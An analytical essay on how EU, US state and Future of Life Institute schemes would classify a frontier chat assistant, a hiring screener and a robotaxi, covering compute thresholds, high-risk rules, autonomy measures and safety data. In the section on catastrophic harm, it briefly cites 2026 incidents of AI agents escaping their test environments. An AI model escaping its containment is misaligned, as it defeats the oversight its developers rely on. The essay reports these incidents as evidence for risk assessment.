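Outsiders who do not know how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on can estimate its training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed the chips achieve and the length of the run. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and gets 40% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is over both legal thresholds and under a third of the Future of Life Institute's cap of 10^27.

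Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. If a company offered it today, the EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, but California would not class it as a frontier model. The EU's rules would not apply to it immediately, because models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of published models, puts Grok 3 and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, at several times 10^26 FLOP. Both are therefore above every threshold in force but below 10^27. Such estimates are possible partly because xAI has publicly discussed the size of its computing cluster.

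There seems to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They are unlikely to be below 10^25, since GPT-4 passed that figure in 2023, and they are probably above 10^26 too. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The largest developers' assistants are the most likely to be among that handful, but this is an inference from who the developers are. The legal classification depends on a compute figure that only the developer has.

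The uncertainty is worst at 10^27, where the Institute's proposal would replace a set of duties with a ban. A training run a few times larger than Grok 4's would cross that threshold, and nobody outside the company could tell by using the assistant. Errors in counting compute also matter more there. Developers now use a good deal of compute for reinforcement learning, which counts under SB 53, but estimates based on parameters and tokens that cover only the first stage of training will miss it.

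An assistant may send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Since the compute rules apply to each model, the same assistant can use both a systemic-risk model and an ordinary general-purpose model, and users have no way to know which class of model wrote their answer. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller variant still falls under the EU's rules, because it counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one it came from did.

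### Does a product for everything have a high-risk use?

The EU's high-risk rules concern the assistant as a system and depend on its specific intended use. General conversation is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes scoring exams and selecting job applicants, and a chat assistant is not a safety component of a car or a lift. On a plain reading, it therefore falls into a lower category of systems with transparency duties. Its provider must tell people they are dealing with an AI and make generated content detectable as AI-generated. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the first duty applies from 2 August 2026 to systems that reach the market after that day, and the duty to mark generated content applies from 2 December 2026.

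The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 could make a frontier chat assistant high-risk. Paragraph 12 covers providers that present a system as broadly applicable in their instructions, contracts, terms, policies, marketing or technical documents. If they do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would deem its intended purpose to include those uses, and the system would be high-risk. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. An assistant that can read and rank a hundred CVs easily meets that condition. To avoid the high-risk classification, a provider would have to describe the limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

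OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, for example, included a real exclusion. They told users not to use output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material impact on that person, such as credit, education, employment or medical decisions. This covers hiring and exam scoring fairly well. It does not clearly cover safety functions in electricity networks, which are also on the Act's list, because the output there is not about a person. The company could exclude those in a separate usage policy.

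Marketing is harder to get right. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT to companies as a general assistant for office work. If a sales page shows a recruiter pasting in applications and asking for a shortlist, the exclusion in the terms doesn't count under paragraph 12. If the page only shows a recruiter drafting a job advert, the exclusion might hold. But large companies publish thousands of pages of examples, customer stories and help articles, and "consistently" is a hard standard to meet across all of them. A strict regulator could probably find a contradiction at any of the big providers. Under the draft, a frontier chat assistant is therefore high-risk unless its maker has been unusually careful to keep its marketing consistent with its terms.

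It is unclear whether the draft interprets the law correctly. The Act puts reasonably foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, yet paragraph 12 treats foreseeability as evidence of what the provider intended, at least when the provider has been vague. A provider could reply that failing to forbid a use is different from intending it. It could also point to Article 25 of the Act, the rule on redirecting a product to a listed use, which expressly covers general-purpose systems that start outside the high-risk class. The legislators evidently expected many general-purpose systems to start outside that class, since the provision would rarely apply to them if most started inside it.

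A practical argument for the Commission's position is that if vagueness kept a system out of the high-risk class, the providers with the broadest products would have the least reason to describe them. A company selling a hiring tool would also face duties that the provider of a general assistant doing the same job would not. The draft pushes providers either to rule out the sensitive uses or to meet the requirements for them.

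Most providers would presumably rule out high-risk uses. The high-risk duties include risk management, logging, data governance, human oversight and registration in an EU database, and the Commission's examples are systems with a specific job, such as border control. It is hard to see how a provider would show that one model's training data is suitable for exams, loans and asylum claims. Rewriting the terms and sales pages is far cheaper. The assistant would then leave the high-risk class without any change to the model, and its users could still ask it to rank applicants.

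None of this is settled. The Commission took comments on the draft high-risk guidelines until 23 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines* (2026). It adopted final guidelines on transparency in July, but Mondaq's update from that summer still describes the high-risk guidelines as a draft. The high-risk rules for listed uses do not apply until December 2027, which leaves time for providers to revise their websites and for the Commission to change its position.

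### Autonomy in plain chat and in agent mode

In plain chat, a 2026 frontier assistant belongs in the Future of Life Institute's Tier 2 for the same reasons as o3. In agent mode, autonomy becomes the third strong trait if the model can carry out long tasks without much help.

The best-known measurements of this come from METR, which evaluates AI models. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that it completes in half its attempts. GPT-4, which the Institute lists as lacking strong autonomy, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The latest clear measurement is for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026 at 16 hours or more. A task that takes a person two working days would ordinarily count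 as many-step, so the horizons support the move to Tier 3.

However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are that long, so "16 hours or more" is a lower bound. The tasks also come mostly from software and related fields and have results that a computer can score. An agent may do much worse at a job where success is a matter of opinion. A 50% horizon means that the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length. An employer would be unlikely to leave someone with that record unsupervised for two days, and the Institute does not say what success rate makes autonomy "strong". The failure rate is less reassuring for deliberate misuse, since an attacker can often run an agent again at little cost.

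If autonomy is a capability rather than a setting, the plain chat version is also in Tier 3. The developer in this case sells both versions and built the scaffold itself, so it could not plausibly claim to be unaware that its chat model can act.

The Tier 4 speed limit could also affect a popular assistant. At full power, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would together reach 10^20 FLOP per second, and a large provider probably uses at least as many to serve its customers. If the limit applied to a whole service, an assistant could be banned because it has many users. Aguirre's method avoids this because it starts counting from a single output.

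### How much harm could it do?

A tier is too low only if the system could do harm that the tier does not provide for. SB 53's list of catastrophic incidents is a convenient way to sort the evidence, which is strongest for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI (2026) designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. The company limits the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests, so the designation describes the model more than the product most people use. OpenAI also made this judgement under its own rules. Still, a company gains little from a finding that obliges it to restrict its flagship model, so the finding should probably count for more than a finding of low risk would.

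The evidence on weapons is more mixed. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, the worst level it has defined.

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test whether language models from mid-2025 helped them with laboratory work in biology, and found no significant effect on the primary endpoint. The trial is better evidence than a questionnaire about viruses, because much of the difficulty in biology is in handling cells and liquids, which a model cannot do. It counts against the idea that a chat assistant could already turn an amateur into a competent lab worker. But the models are more than a year old, no comparable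 trial with 2026 models has appeared, and a null result from 153 people does not rule out a modest effect. The result also does not conflict with Anthropic's finding, which concerns people who already have skills and equipment.

SB 53's remaining category is a model that evades control. Evidence of this includes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their test environments. Together, these findings make it plausible that a frontier assistant's model could contribute to a catastrophe, most clearly in agent mode and with its safeguards off, but they aren't enough to estimate the probability.

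### The verdicts

| Scheme | Plain chat | Agent mode | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute rules | Systemic-risk model | The same | The developer's figure, though a total below 10^25 FLOP is very unlikely |
| California, New York and Illinois | Frontier model from a large frontier developer | The same | Undisclosed compute, probably above 10^26 FLOP |
| EU high-risk rules | Transparency duties only, or high-risk under the draft guidelines | The same, with a stronger case for high-risk | Whether paragraph 12 survives, and how consistently the provider excludes listed uses |
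| Future of Life Institute | Risk Tier 2 | Risk Tier 3 | Whether autonomy means the product's setting; Tier 4 in both modes if training passed 10^27 FLOP |

Only the Institute's tier changes when the developer switches on agent mode. The case for high-risk status gets stronger, because an agent can open a folder of applications and rank them by itself, which makes the listed uses more feasible, but the class stays the same. Classification under the compute laws doesn't change either, since a scaffold adds nothing to training compute. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and large developers define substantial modification in their own frameworks. A developer could reasonably conclude that adding tools without changing the model's parameters doesn't qualify.

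## Where does a hiring screener land?

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules fit a hiring screener unusually well, because its vendor sells it for one purpose and that purpose is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III. Point 4(a) of the list covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people. The provider then has to check whether the system qualifies for one of four exemptions, none of which applies if it profiles people.

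### What counts as recruitment

The European Commission reads point 4(a) broadly in its draft guidelines of May 2026. Recruitment starts when an employer looks for possible applicants and ends when the two sides sign a contract. Selection includes filtering, scoring and ranking, and the rule protects freelancers as well as employees. A system is covered if it appreciably influences the hiring decision, for example by drawing up a shortlist, even if it does not decide who gets the job.

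The Commission's reason is that hiring is the main way into the labour market, and a decision at this stage can affect a person's career and income for years. Employers also know far more than applicants about the job and the competition for it.

The screener in this comparison is clearly on the high-risk list because it scores applicants for a recruiter. A tool that helps a candidate adapt a CV to a vacancy is not high-risk, since the candidate runs it and the employer has no control over it. Neither is a tool that only checks job adverts for discriminatory wording.

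### The four exemptions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use if the system is intended for one of these tasks:

- **A narrow procedural task.** Converting documents into structured data or spotting duplicates qualifies. Scoring and ranking do not, and nor does labelling material as more or less useful.
- **Improving the result of a human activity that is already complete.** Software may flag contradictions in a finished assessment, but it may not produce a substantially different one.
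- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** An employer could check anonymised hiring records for bias. The software must not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- **A preparatory task.** Indexing and searching files are examples. The output can be general background for the person deciding, but not a recommendation about a particular applicant.

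Meeting one of these conditions is enough, and the provider does not also have to show that the system is harmless. But if the system meets none of them, the provider cannot get an exemption by arguing that the risk is small. The draft says all four should be read narrowly, guided by whether the system materially influences the decision.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Simply sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, but making a prediction or judgement about them is. *Employment Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, concludes that this rule excludes a substantial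 proportion of personnel software from the exemptions.

The rule also protects the recruiters. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses software to find recruiters' decisions that depart from past practice. The software could fall under the exemption for detecting patterns, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is high-risk.

### A ranking tool and a CV database

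Two tools in the European Commission's draft show where the boundary lies. One compares CVs, skills and past placements with a job description or with historical hiring data. It gives each candidate a score, a rank or a label such as "high fit", and recruiters use the results to draw up a shortlist. They can override the tool, but its scores are a primary input to their decision. The Commission classes this tool as high-risk. It would fail the profiling test too, because predicting how well someone suits a job means evaluating that person.

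The other tool recognises the information in CVs and organises it in an internal database that recruiters can search. It is exempt because it has a limited function and no material effect on who gets selected. The draft is inconsistent about which exemption applies. It calls the work a "narrow procedural task", which is point (a) of Article 6(3), but cites point (d), which covers preparatory tasks. Either could fit. Elsewhere the draft treats converting file formats and sorting degrees into standard categories as preparatory, provided the software attaches no value to the result.

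A third example makes the boundary harder to apply. A recruitment agency's tool searches job boards, social media and the agency's own CV databases for people who meet a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and generates a shortlist. The Commission classes it as high-risk. Yet a recruiter could type the same criteria into the exempt database and get a list of names. Presumably the database is exempt because it only retrieves records, while the sourcing tool judges which profiles match. But many search functions put the "most relevant" results first, and a vendor that adds this to a CV database is probably ranking candidates.

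The screener tested here is a ranking tool in the Commission's sense, so it is high-risk.

### Why the recruiter's final say does not matter

A screener that rejects people automatically and one that sends every score to a recruiter are both high-risk. Under paragraph 70 of the draft, classification depends on whether the intended purpose includes a listed use, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. The vendor therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that its product only advises.

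Under paragraph 71, human involvement has a small role as evidence that a system's task fits an exemption. Suppose a recruiter reads every application and writes an assessment, and the software then checks the text for contradictions. The recruiter's work helps to show that the software only improves a completed assessment. If the software scores the applications first and the recruiter reads the scores, the recruiter's involvement doesn't help to show this. So a provider cannot obtain an exemption just by adding a requirement for human review.

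The AI Act differs most sharply from grading by autonomy in how it treats human oversight. Under the Future of Life Institute's scheme, a system with significant human oversight lacks strong autonomy, which lowers its tier. The AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk systems to supply human oversight, and doing so does not lower the system's class.

The draft's examples suggest why the Commission gives so little weight to a human decision. Staff at an employment agency may rely heavily on a system's recommendations because they have so many applications to handle. In another, an employer uses software for background checks and may exclude applicants flagged as "high risk" before anyone opens their files. A person takes part in both processes but may never consider the applicants the software ranked lowest.

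A drawback of this approach is that it puts a vendor whose customers review every file carefully in the same class as one whose customers never look past the top ten. The difference shows up only later, in how well each vendor meets its duties.

### Linked systems and agents

A vendor could also try to avoid the high-risk class by splitting the screener into three modules, one to extract facts from CVs, one to compare them with the job requirements and one to sort the results. The extraction module might be exempt if sold alone. Under paragraph 75, however, regulators would assess the modules as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and the extraction module would then lose its exemption.

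The paragraph extends this to agents that work through linked actions. An employer might have one agent collect applications, another research the applicants and a third decide whom to invite. If the agents together serve a listed purpose, they form one high-risk system. Paragraph 76 excludes functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the assessment. An interview scheduler that starts work after a recruiter has chosen the candidates should therefore remain exempt.

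The draft is not entirely clear about agents. Paragraph 90 denies the exemptions to a system that is part of a complex system influencing a decision, "or" part of interconnected systems such as agentic ones. Read literally, this means the scheduler would lose its exemption just by being connected to an agent. Paragraph 75 requires the linked actions to serve a high-risk purpose together, which is more sensible and probably what the Commission means.

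The draft also does not settle who counts as the provider when an employer buys the modules from different companies, though it may well be the employer. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, warns that an organisation can take on a provider's duties by creating an agent to sift CVs, using a general-purpose tool for that job or putting its own brand on another company's high-risk system. A personnel department could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code.

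### The duties and the start date

The provider of a high-risk screener must write technical documentation and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, in addition to duties such as risk management and human oversight. Before the first sale, it must declare that the product conforms to the Act, add the CE mark found on regulated goods in the EU and register the system in an EU database. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, so the provider would assess the screener itself.

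An employer that buys the screener is a deployer and has lighter duties. According to Data Protection Report, these include telling the people affected that AI is in use and assigning competent staff to oversee it.

The vendor of the exempt CV database avoids these duties, but it must write down which exemption applies and why the software does not profile anyone, then register the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, shortened the registration form but kept the requirement. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the written assessment and can penalise a provider that misclassified its product to avoid the rules. Because exempt vendors must register, the authorities have a list of products to check.

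The same regulation moved the start date for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date applies regardless of when the standards appear. The guidelines may be final well before then. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor's blog, reports that the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

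Many screeners will not have to comply even in December 2027. The European Parliament and Council exempted high-risk systems already on the market by that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so one lawful sale by then is enough to qualify. A vendor could launch a screener in November 2027 and sell the same design to new customers for years without taking on the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

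Software vendors rarely go long without changing a product, which limits the value of this exemption. But it gives them a reason to avoid redesigning an old screener, even in ways that might make it fairer. There could also be disputes over whether retraining the model on new hiring data changes its design.

### Other employment laws and the human decision

Other laws still apply to a system that is exempt from the high-risk class, and several of them depend on how much a human decides. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

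A screener seems to fall outside Article 22 if a recruiter makes the final choice, but a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made this less certain. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A similar argument could apply to hiring. If 400 people apply and the recruiter opens only the 20 highest-ranked files, the other 380 have in effect been rejected on their scores alone.

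New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, a published summary of the audit and notice to candidates. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor or overrides a human conclusion. An employer that treats the screener's score as one of several equal factors does not need an audit.

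This leaves the employer to judge its own reliance on the tool, and outsiders can hardly check that judgment. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), looked for the required audits at 391 employers and found 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit may have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. The EU's test has a similar weakness because providers classify their own systems, but a provider's sales material is easier to inspect than a recruiter's habits.

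California has taken both approaches. Its September 2026 law applies only to firing decisions made by AI alone, so it would not cover a screener of job applicants. The state's civil rights regulations on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025, also cover software that facilitates a human decision.

Colorado's 2024 AI law was close to the EU model. As first passed, it covered systems that make an important decision about a person or are a substantial factor in one, and it exempted narrow procedural tasks. The legislature later postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 while work on a replacement continued, so the 2024 text describes the original design but may not match what Colorado employers must do now.

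### The tiers for autonomy and compute

The Future of Life Institute's scheme would probably put the screener in Risk Tier 0, with no duties. The screener has one narrow job, so it lacks generality, and it produces a list for a recruiter to act on, so it lacks autonomy. An employer could let it send rejections automatically, so that no person read an application before it was rejected. The tier might still be 0, because sending a rejection email is hardly the kind of complex action that the Institute's definition describes.

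Intelligence is the doubtful trait, because a vendor may well advertise that its screener ranks applicants better than a recruiter does. If the rankings are better, the screener is in Tier 1 and needs a safety audit. The claim would be hard to test, because an employer sees how the people it hires perform but not how the rejected applicants would have done.

The compute rules do not cover the screener's own model. If the model has 100 million parameters and its vendor trained it on 10 billion tokens, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model a thousand times larger, trained on the same number of tokens, would still be far below it.

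A different vendor might build a screener on a frontier language model, which probably exceeds the threshold. The model's developer then has the duties for systemic risk, while the screener's vendor still has the high-risk duties for the product. To meet those high-risk duties, the vendor needs information from the developer, such as the model's known weaknesses. The European Parliament and Council therefore require a written agreement between the two on information, technical access and other help. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

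### The harm behind the high tier

The high-risk class addresses the danger that a screener unfairly denies people jobs, perhaps at many employers that use the same product. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested for unfair screening in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They took more than 500 CVs and more than 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, and gave the CVs names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women. They then used three language models to measure how closely each CV matched a job description, which is one way for a screener to rank applicants.

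The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of cases and female-associated names in 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage in every case. These percentages measure how often the researchers found a significant preference, not how large it was. The study simulated screening with openly available models. A commercial screener might do better if it hid names from its model or corrected for bias.

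A later experiment found bias in the opposite direction. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), asked chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, to choose candidates to interview. When they added realistic details such as a description of the company's culture, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different kinds of model and different tasks. Together they suggest that a vendor cannot assume which group its product will disadvantage, and has to test the product as customers will use it.

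Such testing often requires data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which EU law generally protects from processing. The European Parliament and Council allow providers to use this data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Providers must restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission also covers deployers and providers of systems that are not high-risk, but only providers of high-risk systems must look for bias.

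None of this harm is catastrophic as SB 53 defines it. A biased screener might cost applicants more than $1 billion in lost wages over several years, but that would not be property damage from a single incident. The EU is justified in classing the screener as high-risk because of the harm its system was designed to address. A low class in the other systems does not understate the screener's catastrophic risk.

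### The screener's classification

| Scheme | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | High-risk | Removing the scores and rankings, so that the product only organises CVs; human review makes no difference |
| Future of Life Institute | Probably Risk Tier 0 | Tier 1 if the ranking is as good as an expert's |
| EU compute rules | No duties for the screener's own model | A systemic-risk model underneath, whose developer would have the duties |
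| California, New York and Illinois compute laws | Not covered | A frontier model underneath, again with the duties on its developer |

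## Where does a robotaxi land?

Road vehicles are the one product for which regulators already grade autonomy. Most of them use a scale from SAE International, an engineers' standards body. Its standard J3016 divides the work of driving between the person and the car in six levels:

- Level 0: the person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- Level 1: the car either steers or controls its speed.
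- Level 2: the car does both, but the person has to watch the road and remains the driver.
- Level 3: the car drives itself in certain conditions. The person can look away but must take over when the car asks.
- Level 4: the car drives itself in certain conditions and never needs a person to take over. If something goes wrong, it brings itself to a safe stop.
- Level 5: the car can do this on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

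The "certain conditions" are the operational design domain, which the manufacturer defines by factors such as area, road type, speed, weather and time of day. A robotaxi is Level 4 because nobody in it has to be ready to drive, but it works only inside its domain. Waymo's crash statistics page, *Safety Impact*, notes that none of the company's current cities has much snow. Having remote staff doesn't lower the level, because the car still does the driving.

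The levels do not measure skill. A shuttle that drives slowly around a car park with nobody aboard is Level 4, while a car that can cross a continent under supervision is Level 2. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2, and as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out, its safety depends partly on how well the human monitors it. Tesla's figures show about 5.1 million miles per major collision, against 0.7 million for a US benchmark that includes many older cars. Tesla's figure comes from supervised driving, so it can't show how well the system would drive alone.

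### Who is responsible for the driving

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns legal responsibility according to how the driving is divided between person and vehicle. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. In a private car, the person at the wheel becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or careless driving while the car drives itself. That person still has to insure the car and take over after a valid request to do so.

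A robotaxi has no user-in-charge. A licensed operator takes on the remaining duties, such as dealing with breakdowns. The Act requires safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than the average driver's. The government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

California controls robotaxis through permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. A company that applies to deploy must specify its design domain and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. In October 2023 the Department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors'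 robotaxi company, after a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and a Cruise car then dragged her along the street.

Until July 2026, California police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. They can now send the company a notice of noncompliance. Emergency officials can also order a company to clear its fleet from an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the instruction on to its cars.

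Under both systems, a particular vehicle is examined in particular conditions before the public can ride in it, and no one has to decide whether autonomy is "strong" in general.

### Does a robotaxi drive like an expert?

The Future of Life Institute counts autonomous vehicles as strong in autonomy but not in generality, and doesn't say whether they are strong in intelligence. If a robotaxi drives as well as a human expert, it has two strong traits and belongs in Risk Tier 2, along with o3.

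The most recent peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Waymo's own researchers. It compares 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same types of vehicle, in the same places and on the same kinds of road. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes at each of three levels of severity. Its rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

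Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

That is about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. This larger analysis has not been peer reviewed, but outsiders can check much of it. It uses crash reports that companies must file with a federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo publishes its mileage and the list of crashes it counted. The estimate has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier study of only 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes.

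The reduction in injury crashes ranges by city from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that variation comes from the human drivers, who have 2.49 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate is similar in the two cities, at 0.86 and 0.67. Judging how well the car drives therefore requires its own rate as well as the percentage.

All of these comparisons are with ordinary drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. An expert would be a harder standard to meet. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. In Waymo's own simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other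 driver.

A study by researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re offers a somewhat better benchmark. It compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those for the newest human-driven cars, which have modern aids such as automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. Compared with all human drivers, the figures were 88% and 92%. So better cars explain little of the gap, though the study can't separate skilled drivers from unskilled ones. The Swiss Re study was still in peer review when Waymo last described it.

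Even so, the expert standard looks attainable. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is between a fifth and a sixth of the human rate, so an expert with a third of the average driver's rate would still have nearly twice Waymo's. Expert drivers may be better than that, but the margin is large enough that the robotaxi's intelligence probably counts as strong, at least inside its design domain.

The figures exclude motorways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. There is also no separate result for deaths. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a few hundred million miles are too few to show a reliable difference.

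The verdict also applies to Waymo rather than to robotaxis in general. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers the reports of every company that files with NHTSA, but it compares the mix of crash types, not the rates. Its results match Waymo's in that intersection and single-vehicle crashes have fallen most. An older paper, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), compared rates using early data from San Francisco, where Cruise's driverless cars had more crashes per mile than Waymo's. The sample was small, at about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise.

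Under the Institute's count, a robotaxi that drives worse than an expert does not have strong intelligence, so it drops to Tier 1 and needs only a safety audit. The better robotaxi needs registration before training and official approval of a risk estimate. A regulator that used this count would be strictest with the safest operator, because greater competence makes a system more dangerous if it might escape human control but mostly makes a car safer.

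A robotaxi company is at least well placed to produce that risk estimate, because it has millions of recorded hours of operation and an agreed way to count failures, which few AI developers have. But crash rates measure everyday harm and are little help in estimating the risk of rare events that affect many cars at once.

### Aguirre's exemption

Aguirre's example of an autonomous but narrow system is the self-driving car. Existing regulation, which he calls "significant", would continue to apply to it, but the safe harbour for narrow systems would exempt its developer from his strict liability rule. The developer would still need an approved safety case. Waymo already writes a safety case for its own software release decisions.

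This is compatible with Tier 2, since a system can have two strong traits and still lack the third that triggers strict liability. But the exemption depends heavily on existing regulation, which varies by country. In the UK, the 2024 Act makes a company responsible for the driving. Without such a law, an injured cyclist might have to prove which company was at fault for a neural network's mistake. Aguirre proposed strict liability for other systems because of this difficulty. The argument for exempting cars is therefore stronger when the concern is catastrophe than when it is compensation.

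### High-risk in the EU, but under vehicle law

The hiring screener is high-risk because its use is on a list in the AI Act. A robotaxi's software is high-risk under Article 6(1) instead, which covers AI in products that the EU already regulates for safety. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party assessment before it goes on sale.

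A component is a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The provider has some control over whether a component has a safety function, because that depends on what the system is for, but much less over whether its failure would be dangerous. In the Commission's example, lane assistance sold as a convenience is still a safety component if it could steer a car into a collision. Software that does all the steering and braking also qualifies. Cars need approval from a national authority before sale (type approval), so the second condition is met too.

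Driving software is therefore high-risk, but very few of the high-risk duties apply to it directly. The Act lists the EU's product laws in two sections of Annex I. Products in Section A, such as lifts and toys, must meet the Act's own requirements if their AI is high-risk. Vehicle law is in Section B, and the draft confirms that only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 apply to Section B products.

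Article 112 covers reviews of the Act, and Articles 102 to 109 amend other laws, including the two main regulations on vehicle approval. These amendments require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components under those laws. So requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping will apply to a robotaxi company only in the form that vehicle regulators give them.

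Those regulators already have detailed rules. A 2022 Commission regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the manufacturer to define the design domain, demonstrate how it manages safety, pass tests and report problems once the cars are in service. As first adopted, the regulation allowed approval only in small series, which limited passenger cars to 1,500 of each type per year. That limit was a bigger obstacle for a robotaxi company than anything in the AI Act.

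The AI Omnibus's delay of the rules for regulated products makes little difference to robotaxis, because their substantive requirements come from vehicle law. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus would also have added provisions on testing Section B products in real-world conditions. The Commission's draft guidelines are older than the final Omnibus, so the list of applicable articles needs checking against the amended Act.

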